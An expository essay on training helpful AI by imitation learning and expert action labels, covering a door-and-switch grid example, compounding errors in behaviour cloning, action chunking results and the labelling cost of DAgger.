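# Training helpful AI by imitation and ground-truth actions, and where these methods stop scaling

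## Teaching help by showing the right action

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training an AI system by example. A program records what someone who can do a task sees and does, and the system learns to act the same way in the same situations. In a closely related method, a supervisor looks at a situation and names the correct action without performing it, and the system learns to produce that action. Engineers use these methods to train robots, game-playing systems and language models, and can also use them to teach helpful behaviour. For example, a household robot can copy how a carer hands over a cup, and a chat assistant can copy how a good tutor answers.

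In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) briefly dismissed this as a practical way to make helpful systems, saying that such supervision does not scale up easily. How far that is true depends on exactly what a supervisor has to supply.

### States, policies and partners

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to raise its reward, a number for how well things are going. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a game board. An action is what the system does next. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and may give a reward. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and its number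 of steps is the horizon, H. The sequence of states and actions in an episode, $(s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$, is a trajectory.

In imitation learning the trajectories come from an expert, the person or program whose behaviour the learner copies, and each recorded trajectory is a demonstration. The word "expert" flatters some of them. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, prefer "teacher", because nothing in the method requires the copied behaviour to be good. They write the learner's task as choosing the parameters θ that minimise

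$$\sum_{\tau}\sum_{s\in\tau}\ell(\pi_\psi(s),\pi_\theta(s))$$

where $\pi_\psi$ is the expert's policy, $\pi_\theta$ the learner's, and $\ell$ a penalty for disagreement. The inner sum runs over the states in the expert's trajectories and no others. If the expert never stood in some corner of the room, that corner adds nothing to the total, and the learner has no guidance there beyond whatever it can extrapolate.

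Helping involves two agents: the helper, which is the system in training, and the partner, who receives the help (other authors say leader, human or user). *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) gives the standard cooperative set-up: each agent has its own observations and actions, the next state depends on what all of them do, and they share one reward. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the shared reward has the form $R(s, a^{\text{partner}}, a^{\text{helper}}; \theta)$, where θ now stands for what the partner wants. Helping is difficult because the partner knows θ, while the helper starts with only a probability for each value it might take. Researchers call games of this kind assistance games.

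### One door, four kinds of signal

A small grid used by Franzmeyer and colleagues is a good test case. The partner wants an apple in row 2, column 6, and must go through a door in row 2, column 4 to reach it. The door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch in row 1, column 8. At each step a player moves or stays still, and an episode lasts 25 steps. For counting, we assume the helper starts two free cells to the left of the switch and has five actions, which are moving in each of the four directions and staying still.

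A supervisor could teach this by demonstration. An expert plays in the helper's place, and the record lists each action with the state in which the expert took it: right, right, then stay 23 times. The supervisor must be able to do the task and spend time doing it, but doesn't have to judge anything the learner does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classifies feedback by whether the labeller passively watches behaviour, generates it, or shares in generating it. Generating it is usually the most expensive. Gavenski and colleagues note that datasets that include actions are uncommon in the real world and costly to create, because someone must record people at the controls or first train another program to act as the teacher.

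With ground-truth actions, the supervisor looks at a state, whoever brought it about, and writes down the correct action for that step. If the learner has strayed to row 1, column 5, the label there is "right". Each episode needs 25 such labels. Surveys also call this method action advice. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes that it takes mental effort, because to recommend something other than what the agent did, a person has to imagine what would have happened instead and see that it ends better. Some states also have no single correct action. Once the partner is through the door and on its way to the apple, nothing the helper does matters, so all five actions are equally correct. The supervisor still has to enter one of them, and training will then penalise the learner for taking any of the other four.

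Judging each step demands less of a supervisor than showing the right action. The supervisor watches the helper act and marks each move as good or bad, which requires recognising a bad move but not necessarily knowing the best one. These labels also give the helper less information. If five actions are available, marking one as bad still leaves four to choose from. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes step labels as the gold standard for identifying which step caused a failure, but also as expensive, because someone with expertise has to go through whole trajectories one step at a time, unless a formal verifier can do the checking. PRM800K, a public dataset described in *FindTheFlaws* (2025), contains 800,000 human labels marking individual steps of model-written mathematics as correct or incorrect.

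The last option is to reward the outcome, giving 1 if the partner has eaten the apple by step 25 and 0 otherwise. The person who supplies this one number per episode need not know that the switch exists. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* that feedback on whole trajectories spares people from labelling every state and action. But the learner has to find out by trial and error which of its 25 actions earned the point, and a helper that reached the switch by accident scores the same as one that went there because the partner was waiting.

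The first two signals instruct the learner with information that doesn't depend on the action it just took, while the last two evaluate that action. In this grid, the ground-truth labels for one episode can carry at most about 58 bits of information (25 × log₂ 5), the good-or-bad marks at most 25, and the final reward at most 1. The actual amounts can be lower because signals can be predictable, as when three "stay" labels in a row make the fourth easy to guess.

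### Does the detail pay for itself?

If a single number per episode could train a model as well as 25 labels, the cost of labels would matter little. Researchers have compared the two mostly on mathematical reasoning, where each written line of a solution counts as a step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) places training methods on a scale by how closely they supervise the process. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a pretrained model to reproduce given outputs, is at the most process-based end, and RL on final answers alone is at the other.

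*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two kinds of evaluation by training reward models, which are programs that score solutions, and having each one pick the best of 500 candidate solutions. The models trained on judgements of each step beat those trained on outcomes at every training set size. A large reward model replaced the human judges in this comparison. Part of the gap came from solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which a check of the final answer accepts. The same problem occurs on the grid when the helper blunders onto the switch.

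*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that learning from episode totals is statistically no harder than learning from a reward at each step, up to polynomial factors in the horizon $H$ (the episode length). The method fits a reward for each step so that the fitted rewards add up to the observed totals, then trains on the fitted rewards. The proof assumes that the data cover the states and actions the new policy will use, and the polynomial factor is not small. The bound on the error grows with $H^{3/2}$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so doubling the episode length requires eight times as many episodes to guarantee the same accuracy, other things equal. This is an upper bound, so the number actually needed may be lower. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap seen in practice comes from weak algorithms rather than a lack of information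 in the totals.

Both results compare one kind of evaluation with another. They don't show how much a demonstration or a ground-truth action is worth, because instruction gives the learner the action itself, which no amount of scoring does directly.

### Moving the switch, changing the goal

Two variations on the grid test the same labels. In one, the switch moves to row 1, column 2, on the other side of the helper. In the other, the switch stays where it was, but the grid has had a second door from the start, with a pear behind it and its own switch in row 1, column 2. Every original label stays correct while the partner wants the apple, but not once the partner wants the pear.

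| Signal from the original grid | Switch moved | Partner wants the pear |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: right, right, stay | Ends on an empty cell | Opens the wrong door |
| Ground-truth first action: right | Wrong; should be left | Wrong; should be left |
| Judgement: "moving right is good" | Wrong | Wrong |
| Reward: 1 if the partner eats the apple | Still correct | Wrong; pays for an unwanted apple |

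The outcome reward still works after the first change because it doesn't depend on the switch, but it fails after the second. A reward for "the partner got what it wanted" would still work, but whoever gives it has to know what the partner wanted, and often only the partner knows that.

The wrong answers in the two right-hand columns look alike but are different failures. If the helper can see the switch, moving the switch changes the state. The old labels are still correct for the old states but don't cover the new ones. More data would fix that, and so would a learner that has picked up the general rule of walking to the switch wherever it is. It is hard to say from first principles how much data is needed. With 30 free cells there are 870 ways to place two players, and if the switch can be in any of the 30 cells, a complete table has 26,100 entries. A learner that memorises needs nearly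 all of them, while one that generalises well may need only a tiny fraction.

The starting state is the same whichever goal the partner has, so the dataset contains two different correct actions for one state. A learner that fits this data well will move right about as often as the partners in its demonstrations wanted apples. More labels of the same kind only make its estimate of that proportion more precise. The learner needs additional input, either an explicit statement of the goal or the partner's movements so far, if these reveal which door the partner is heading for. The supervisor needs the same information, or the labels will be wrong.

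The partner also watches the helper. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) models this as a game in which the helper commits to a policy at the start of each episode, which the partner observes and responds to. In the door grid, a partner that trusts its helper might walk straight to the closed door and wait, while one that has learned to expect no help might never go near it. Demonstrations by a competent helper contain only trusting partners, but a half-trained helper will tend to meet partners that don't expect help.

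### What the 2021 remark claims

In their introduction, Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that several kinds of supervision could produce altruistic behaviour (behaviour that benefits another agent): ground-truth actions at each time step, RL with suitable rewards, and imitation learning. But they write that "none of the approaches above scale up easily", because some need a large amount of supervision and others need carefully designed rewards, which are easy to misstate and can then lead to unwanted behaviour. The first problem applies to action labels and imitation, and the second applies to RL.

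This is thin evidence, because the sentence motivates the paper's own method, which rewards the helper for widening the partner's choices, and the experiments include no helper that learned from action labels or by imitation. The baseline called "supervised" learns by RL from the partner's own reward, despite its name. The paper leaves out inverse RL, a technique for inferring a reward from demonstrations, because it needs demonstrations and because an expert partner's policy would depend on the helper's policy. The second reason is the paper's best argument for its claim about imitation, and it is the same problem about trust as in the door grid, but the paper doesn't test it experimentally.

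The word "easily" also deserves some attention. A method that takes ten million labels does scale if someone is willing to pay for ten million labels and the labels stay correct. An expensive success would therefore not refute the remark, and a small failed experiment would not establish it. It becomes testable once it is broken into narrower questions, which may well have different answers:

- What do the labels cost? On the grid each one takes a glance. In medicine or law it may take a specialist's hour, unless a program can supply it.
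- Do errors grow over a long episode? *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) starts from the fact that a learner's predictions affect the states it sees next, so that one slip can carry it outside its data, where it slips again (compounding error).
- Does the skill carry over to environments that were not in the training data, as when the switch moves? Here the number of distinct environments among the demonstrations may matter more than the number of demonstrations.
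- What happens when the partner has a different goal, or reacts differently to being helped? A larger dataset helps with this only if it contains such partners and the learner has some way to tell which one it is dealing with.

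## Behaviour cloning and the growth of errors

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, uses supervised learning to train a model to predict the expert's action from the state. It is also the form for which theorists have most closely studied whether errors accumulate over a long episode. The standard answer from 2010 was that they can grow with the square of the episode's length. Work since 2024 has revised that answer. Errors need not grow this way when a system chooses from a list of actions, but they can grow far faster when its actions are continuous quantities such as forces.

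### From recording to rollout

Training begins with n demonstrations of H steps each. The program ignores their order and treats them as nH separate examples, each pairing a state with the action the expert took there. A loss function then scores the policy's prediction on every example. Under the 0-1 loss a wrong action costs 1 and a right one costs 0, so the average loss is just the error rate. This suits proofs but not training, because a small adjustment to the policy usually flips no prediction and leaves the loss where it was. Engineers therefore often train with the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. A policy that gave it 0.9 pays 0.11, one that gave it 0.5 pays 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 pays 4.6. With $\mathcal{D}$ for the collection of all nH recorded pairs, the learner picks

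$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The log loss scores whole episodes as well as individual steps. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities are the same for every policy. Minimising the log loss therefore selects the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most likely, as Cao and Xie (2026) point out in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*.

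After training, the policy acts for H steps without the expert, and each action affects the state it sees next. The training loss covers only states the expert visited, so the policy can perform very differently in this rollout than its loss suggests.

In the door grid, the demonstration was "right" twice, then "stay" 23 times. A policy that always chooses "stay" matches 23 of the 25 labels, an error rate of 8%. But in its own episodes it never leaves the starting cell, where the correct action is "right", so it is wrong for almost the whole episode and the door never opens. A training curve that ended at 92% accuracy would not show this failure.

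### The quadratic bound

Suppose the learner errs on a fraction ε of the expert's states, averaged over the H steps. Start the learner and a deterministic expert (one that always does the same thing in the same state) from the same state, and give both the same luck. While they choose the same actions they stay in the same states, and these are the expert's states, so the measured error rate applies. The chance that they part for the first time at step h is at most $\varepsilon_h$, the error rate at that step. The chance that they part anywhere is at most the sum of these, which is Hε. After they part, the learner can at worst lose everything the episode had to offer, a total reward of at most R. Writing J for a policy's expected total reward,

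$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;R\cdot H\cdot\varepsilon$$

If the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, R is 1 and the bound grows in proportion to H. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals H and the bound is H²ε. Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived this quadratic growth in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. It does not appear in analyses of ordinary supervised learning, which assume that test cases do not depend on earlier predictions.

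With H = 100 and an error rate of 0.01 per step, an episode is free of errors with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366. If the learner never recovers from its first error, it loses every step from then on, about 37 steps on average. If each error affects only one step and the learner then carries on as before, it loses about 1 step. The following table repeats these calculations for longer episodes and a lower error rate, with a reward of 1 per step.

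| H | ε | Error-free episodes | Steps lost, no recovery | Steps lost, one per error | Bound H²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 37% | 37 | 1 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 13% | 114 | 2 | 400 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 90% | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 82% | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |

At the higher error rate, the bound is uninformative because a 100-step episode can't lose more than 100 steps. The quadratic pattern is clearer at the lower rate, where doubling the episode length almost quadruples the loss when the policy can't recover from errors. Even at this rate, the bound is about twice the loss, because it counts the whole episode as lost after any error, although an error halfway through can affect only the second half.

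Is the pessimistic column realistic? *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* calls the bound tight, meaning that problems exist in which the loss really does grow with the square of the horizon. One of its examples, due to Kääriäinen, concerns a learner that predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training the previous item is always correct, but at test time it is the learner's own output. The expected number of mistakes is

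$$\frac{H}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12$$

which for H = 100 and ε = 0.01 comes to about 29. The formula fits a sequence with two possible tracks, where one slip puts the learner on the wrong track and only another slip puts it back. So a learner can recover by accident and still get 29 items wrong, after scoring 99% in training.

How much reward the learner loses depends largely on how easily a mistake can be corrected. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning* measures this with a number u, the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small however long the episode, and the lost reward is at most uHε, which is linear in H. But ε now means the error rate on the learner's own states, and this can be high if the learner has never seen how to recover. In the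 door grid, a helper that wanders one cell too far left loses only a step or two if it knows to turn round, but it has no demonstration of turning round. Methods such as DAgger can lower this error rate by asking the expert what to do in states the learner has reached.

### What log loss changes

The classical bound takes ε as given. It does not account for how small ε becomes after n demonstrations, or for the fact that longer demonstrations contain more labels. A 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra, which Cao and Xie restate, accounts for both, and the resulting bound depends little on the horizon.

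The deterministic case needs only a little algebra. Suppose the learner chooses among a finite set Π of deterministic policies, and the expert's policy is one of them. Take a candidate that would part from the expert somewhere in an episode with probability q. It agrees with all n demonstrations with probability $(1-q)^n$, which is at most $e^{-qn}$. Adding this up over all the candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that still fits the data satisfies

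$$q\;\le\;\frac{\log|\Pi|+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

The bound does not depend on the episode length H. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, a policy that fits the data departs from the expert in at most about 1.8% of episodes, whether these last 10 steps or 10,000. The lost reward is at most R times q, where R is the maximum total reward per episode and q is the fraction of episodes in which the policy departs from the expert. If a task gives a reward of 1 on completion, the loss is at most 0.018 at any length. If it gives a reward of 1 at every step, the limit is 1.8 when H is 100 and 3.7 when H is 200, so it grows linearly with H instead of quadratically. Log loss extends the argument to policies that output probabilities, because it compares candidates by the likelihood they assign to whole trajectories.

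This doesn't contradict the 2010 theorem. A learner that deviates from the expert in at most 1.8% of episodes must have a per-step error rate well below 1.8% when episodes are long and mistakes are isolated, and putting that smaller ε into R·H·ε gives much the same answer. The quadratic bound is still correct if ε stays fixed as episodes get longer, but in practice longer demonstrations also provide more labels.

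The improvement also requires a policy that shares its parameters across steps, as a neural network does when it applies the same weights at every step. Cao and Xie also cite a lower bound of order H²/n, which Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2020 for policies stored as lookup tables. The two results are consistent because log|Π| can itself grow with H. The door grid has 870 ways to place two players, so a single table with five possible actions can be filled in 5⁸⁷⁰ ways, and log|Π| is about 1,400. If the learner keeps a separate table for each of the 25 steps, log|Π| rises to about 35,000. It then grows in proportion to H, and with a reward at every step the bound is quadratic again.

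Experts who sometimes act at random are harder to copy. A single disagreement rules out a candidate policy if the expert is deterministic, but if the expert is stochastic the disagreement may be chance, and telling a 50% habit from a 52% habit takes many observations. For stochastic experts, Cao and Xie give a rate of $H\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$ with a reward at every step. This is still not quadratic in $H$, but halving the loss takes four times as many demonstrations, rather than twice as many as with a deterministic expert. Foster, Block and Misra also showed that the slower rate, of order $\sqrt{1/n}$, is unavoidable if the expert may be suboptimal. People who demonstrate help are usually both inconsistent and suboptimal, so this rate is probably the more relevant one.

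The expert's policy may also lie outside Π. For instance, if a helper's camera can't see the switch but the expert could, no setting of the helper's parameters reproduces the expert's behaviour. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies this case, in which the learner may be unable to stay on the expert's path, and defines a condition on Π under which efficient imitation algorithms still avoid quadratic compounding. With plain behaviour cloning, part of ε no longer shrinks as n grows, so R·H·ε is again the relevant bound and more demonstrations of the same kind don't help.

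Foster, Block and Misra also ran experiments in which they varied the length of the episodes. They cloned expert policies in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged robot has to walk, and in BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. Longer episodes did not significantly widen the gap between learner and expert in either environment. Two environments are a small sample, but quadratic growth could have appeared in either. The Walker2d result is more surprising because the robot's actions are continuous, and for continuous actions the worst case is much worse than quadratic.

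### When actions are continuous

A robot arm's actions are continuous quantities, such as a force or a target position. Under the 0-1 loss, a learner that outputs 0.5001 where the expert chose 0.5000 has made an error. The learner is then wrong at every step, so ε is 1 and the bounds above give no useful guarantee. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner also can't make the probabilistic distances behind the log-loss result small when the expert is deterministic and the actions are continuous.

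The natural fix is to measure how far the learner's action is from the expert's, and then ask how this distance grows. Assume that changing the state or the action alters the next state by no more than the size of the change, and that changing the state alters the policy's action by no more than the size of that change. If the learner's state is already off by d, its action can be off by d + ε, where d comes from responding to the wrong state and ε from imperfect imitation. The next state can then be off by d + (d + ε) = 2d + ε. Starting from zero, the gap after t steps can reach $(2^t-1)\varepsilon$, so an imitation error of one millimetre can become more than a metre in ten steps. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that for some system meeting these assumptions, the reward lost over H steps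 does grow in proportion to $2^H\varepsilon$.

One might expect stable systems to be safe. Control theorists call a system exponentially incrementally stable if the effect of any disturbance fades at a steady rate. With x for the state and u for the action, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, write this as

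$$\|x_t-x_t'\|\le C\rho^{\,t-1}\|x_1-x_1'\|+C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\|u_k-u_k'\|,\qquad C\ge1,\;0<\rho<1$$

If C is 1 and ρ is 0.5, a single push loses 99.9% of its effect after ten steps, and a constant error of ε in every action never moves the state by more than 2ε. But the learner's actions depend on the state, so its error isn't constant, and a displaced learner may act in a way that displaces it further.

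For example, suppose a system in state x moves to state 0.5x + u after action u, and the expert stays at x = 0 and always chooses u = 0. Every demonstration is then a row of zeros, with no example of how the expert would respond to a small deviation. The policy u = 0.6x fits this data perfectly, but it makes the next state 1.1x, so a deviation of 0.001 grows to about 14 in 100 steps.

Here a cautious learner could stay safe by doing nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues built harder cases in which caution fails. They pair two systems with two experts. Each expert stabilises its own system but not the other, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which pair is real. Doing nothing would be stable in both systems but would imitate neither expert, and any smooth policy that imitates well destabilises one of the systems. The error in the rollout therefore exceeds the error on the expert's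 states by a factor that grows exponentially in H, even though the system and expert are both smooth, deterministic and stable.

This lower bound applies to every learning algorithm that returns such a smooth, deterministic policy, or one with noise that doesn't depend on the state. That includes inverse RL and offline RL (RL from a fixed dataset), unless they interact further with the environment. When the system itself may be unstable, the bound applies to any algorithm that only receives expert trajectories, whatever form its policy takes. In a simulation of the hard stable system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that standard cloning did very badly, while policies based on diffusion models (which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one) did better. Over time, however, every learned policy did worse than taking random actions or no actions at all.

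These are worst cases. If the expert's states in the toy system had been scattered around zero, the data would have shown the right response to a nudge. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids the blow-up when the expert's trajectories are spread out enough and the expert keeps the system stable. This spread is hard to get from a skilled expert, who rarely strays off course, but Zhang and colleagues show that adding noise to the expert's executed actions can supply it.

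Another option is to divide the continuous range into bins and predict the bin, which turns the problem back into a choice from a list. Cao and Xie prove that with log-loss cloning, the rounding error then grows only polynomially with H if the system is stable and the policy is smooth, meaning that similar states get similar probabilities over the bins. More demonstrations don't reduce the rounding error. The choice of bins also matters, because a learned coding of actions can reproduce the expert's actions accurately on the training data and still violate the smoothness condition, and the loss can then be large. Bins of equal width behave better.

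### Predicting several actions at once

Robot engineers had already found a remedy, action chunking, though they did not agree on why it worked. The policy observes its surroundings once, predicts the next k actions, and carries out some or all of them before observing again. According to Lazzati and colleagues, nearly every large robot-training effort since 2023 has used action chunking.

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of chunking through stability. Between observations, the policy can't respond to its own displacement. This temporarily interrupts the feedback loop that amplified errors in the toy system, which gives a stable system time to settle. They prove that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback from the policy. Many robots meet this condition because the policy outputs a target position and a fast low-level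 controller tracks it.

Lazzati and colleagues tested the explanations for why chunking helps against each other in August 2026. Their most useful comparison is with a delayed policy, which chooses an action at every step based on the observation from k steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy and doesn't commit to a sequence of actions, so it should gain nothing if chunking helps by reducing the number of decisions.

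In theory it gains exactly as much. Under the same smoothness assumptions as before, both kinds of policy have a loss of at most order

$$(k+1)^{H/k}\cdot\varepsilon$$

provided the policy predicts the expert well over the whole chunk. For H = 100 the factor is 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, for the worst single-step policy. With k = 10 it is about 2.6 × 10¹⁰, and with k = 50 it is 2,601. These factors are still enormous, and nobody should read them as forecasts, but they show how strong the effect can be. The reason is simple: the learner has had less time to stray in the older observation, so it looks more like the training data. For robots whose next state is roughly the position the policy asks for, the growth is much milder, of order H² for a single-step policy and H²/k for the other two.

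The experiments used diffusion policies on two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, Libero and Robomimic, which come with human demonstrations. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, that Lazzati and colleagues reported. In the last column, the policy picks a new random delay at every step.

| Tasks | Single-step | Chunked | Delayed | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
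| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero, delay alone does about as well as chunking or better, but on Robomimic it accounts for only part of the gain. The chunked and delayed columns show the best chunk length and the best delay found, which probably makes both look a little better against the single-step policy. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to a kind of averaging. A chunked policy learns to predict each action from the current observation and from each of several earlier ones, so it works like a combination of several predictors. Random delays combine the same predictors without executing any chunks, and they recover most of the missing success. Training several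 separate networks and combining them did better still, raising success on Transport from 12.6% to 41.5%.

Some of the benefit is unrelated to compounding error and comes from how policies handle pauses in the demonstrations. In a drawer-opening task, the demonstrators stopped for several steps when they reached the handle, though nothing in the scene was changing. A policy that sees only the present moment can't tell the start of the pause from its end, so it gives some probability to waiting and some to moving. A policy that looks at an older observation can tell them apart. But pauses don't explain all of the benefit. On several tasks, the single-step policy predicted the expert's actions in the states the expert visited about as well as the other policies did, yet it failed more often in the rollout, as would be expected if errors compounded.

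The methods ranked in the same order on a real robot arm as on Robomimic, in tests with three tasks and 50 demonstrations per task. Delayed policies beat single-step ones but generally did worse than chunking, while policies with random delays matched or beat chunking. All these experiments ran at 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies no longer matched chunking, possibly because people don't revise their movements that often and neighbouring actions in the recording belong to the same movement.

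Chunking can make a helper too slow to react to the person it is helping. At 15 actions per second, a robot executing a chunk of ten actions goes two thirds of a second without using new observations, which is long enough for someone to pull back a hand. The theorems on chunking don't cover this problem, because in them the environment is a fixed system with no partner who changes course halfway through.

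### The expert's own environment

All of these bounds compare the learner with the expert in the environment where the expert was recorded, with the same dynamics and the same distribution of starting states. The error rate ε and the probability q of diverging from the expert are both averages over that environment.

In the door grid, the policies "go right twice, then stay" and "walk to the switch, then stay" both match the expert at every step of every demonstration. Both therefore have a q of zero, and the elimination argument rules out neither, however many demonstrations there are. Once the switch moves, only the policy that walks to the switch still opens the door. No bound in H, n or ε distinguishes the two policies. Which one the learner acquires depends on factors outside the theorems, such as the network's architecture and the variety of grids in its training data.

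## Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Behaviour cloning has no labels for the states a learner reaches through its own errors, because the expert never went there. One remedy is to let the learner act, then ask the expert what it should have done in the states it reached. The best-known method of this kind is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Every answer takes some of the expert's time, and much of the later work is about using less of it.

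### Roll out, label, retrain

DAgger starts with an empty dataset and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of whole episodes. In the first round the expert usually acts instead, which makes that round an ordinary set of demonstrations.
2. Ask the expert for the correct action in every state visited.
3. Add the labelled states to those from all earlier rounds.
4. Train a new policy on the whole dataset by supervised learning.

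In the simplest version, the expert's answers control the episode only in the first round. After that, the learner's own actions do, so when it makes a mistake, the episode continues from there and the resulting bad states enter the data. After the last round, the engineer keeps the policy that did best in validation.

An early policy can visit states that a better one never would, which wastes the expert's labels. The general version therefore lets the expert take some of the steps, with a probability that falls each round. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell found that the simplest version often worked best.

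The guarantee depends on keeping the old data. Each new policy is the one with the lowest error on the data from all rounds so far, and a result from online learning is that the average error of such a sequence approaches $\varepsilon_N$, the error of the best single policy over all rounds. Error in each round is measured on the states that the current policy reached. If the average is low, at least one policy must have a low error on its own states, which behaviour cloning can't guarantee. But if no policy in the class can fit the expert's answers across all the rounds, $\varepsilon_N$ stays high and further rounds don't help.

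### When asking beats copying

How much reward those remaining errors cost depends on u, the most that one wrong action can lose if the expert then takes over. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call this the recoverability parameter, write it as μ and define it as

$$\mu=\max_{s,a,h}\big(Q_h^{*}(s,\pi^*(s))-Q_h^{*}(s,a)\big)_+$$

Here $Q_h^*(s,a)$ is the expected reward from step h onwards if the agent takes action a in state s and the expert acts from then on. The plus sign means that actions better than the expert's count as zero. With n episodes and a deterministic expert, DAgger's lost reward is at most of order

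$$\mu H\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where Π is again the set of candidate policies. When every step can earn 1 and mistakes are easy to undo, this grows linearly with H, a clear improvement on the old quadratic bound for cloning. But cloning with the log loss has a bound of order $R\log|\Pi|/n$, and R is at most H. DAgger's bound is lower only if μH is less than R, or if the policy has separate parameters for each step.

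In the door grid, suppose the helper earns 1 for each of the 25 steps it spends on the switch. A wrong move costs at most two steps, one to go astray and one to come back, so μ is 2. A single table of actions has a log|Π| of about 1,400, as before. Leaving out constants and small logarithmic factors, the bounds on lost reward are:

| Helper's policy | Cloning with log loss | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
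| One table for all 25 steps | 35,000/n | 70,000/n |
| A separate table for each step | 875,000/n | 70,000/n |

DAgger has a worse guarantee than cloning when all steps share one table, but its guarantee is more than twelve times better when each of the 25 steps has its own. Cloning then has to learn each table from the few states the expert visited at that step. Foster and colleagues point out that nearly all practical imitation learning shares parameters across steps, as in the first row.

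They also prove that the lack of improvement extends beyond DAgger. In a problem they construct with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and a μ of 1, every method loses reward of order H/n, whether or not it can question the expert. So no method can beat log-loss cloning for every class of policies, at least when the expert's own policy is among the candidates.

That condition often fails in practice, and even when it holds, asking questions can help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In one example from Foster and colleagues, an episode has only two steps. The expert chooses its first action at random according to a very complicated rule, but its second action is simple. A cloner has to learn the complicated rule. A learner that can ask questions can make a poor first move and then learn to correct it, which takes only a handful of episodes. In another example, one state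 would reveal which of two experts the learner is copying, but neither expert ever visits it. Demonstrations therefore never show this state, and DAgger doesn't look for it, so only a learner that deliberately explores can benefit. The researchers call these examples somewhat contrived, but they expect interaction to help in particular practical problems.

### A hundred thousand labels

Suppose a team runs DAgger for 20 rounds of 50 episodes, with 100 steps per episode. The expert has to supply 20 × 50 × 100 = 100,000 actions. At five seconds each, this takes about 139 hours, or three and a half working weeks. Demonstrating is much quicker, because the expert produces the labels by doing the task. If the robot takes ten actions a second, 1,000 demonstrations of the same length take under three hours.

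Longer tasks can require many more expert labels. For a task of H steps, with a fixed number of episodes per round, the finite-data guarantee in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning* relies on a number of rounds that grows with H². Each episode has H steps, so the total number of labels grows with H³, and doubling the length of the task multiplies the labels by eight. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell suggest that a tighter analysis could reduce the number of rounds to order H, in which case doubling the length would multiply the labels by about four. These label counts are sufficient for a guarantee, but a project may need far fewer.

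The effort of getting labels also depends on whether the expert is a person or a program. In the original experiments, a person supplied the steering for a racing game, but a near-optimal planning program supplied the moves for Super Mario Bros. A program needs only more computing time to produce another hundred thousand labels.

### Stepping in only when needed

Human-gated DAgger saves labels by having an expert watch the learner and take over only when something goes wrong. If the expert took over in a fifth of the 1,000 episodes above, for 20 steps each time, they would supply 4,000 actions instead of 100,000. They would still have to watch all 1,000 episodes, and any bad habit they overlooked would go uncorrected.

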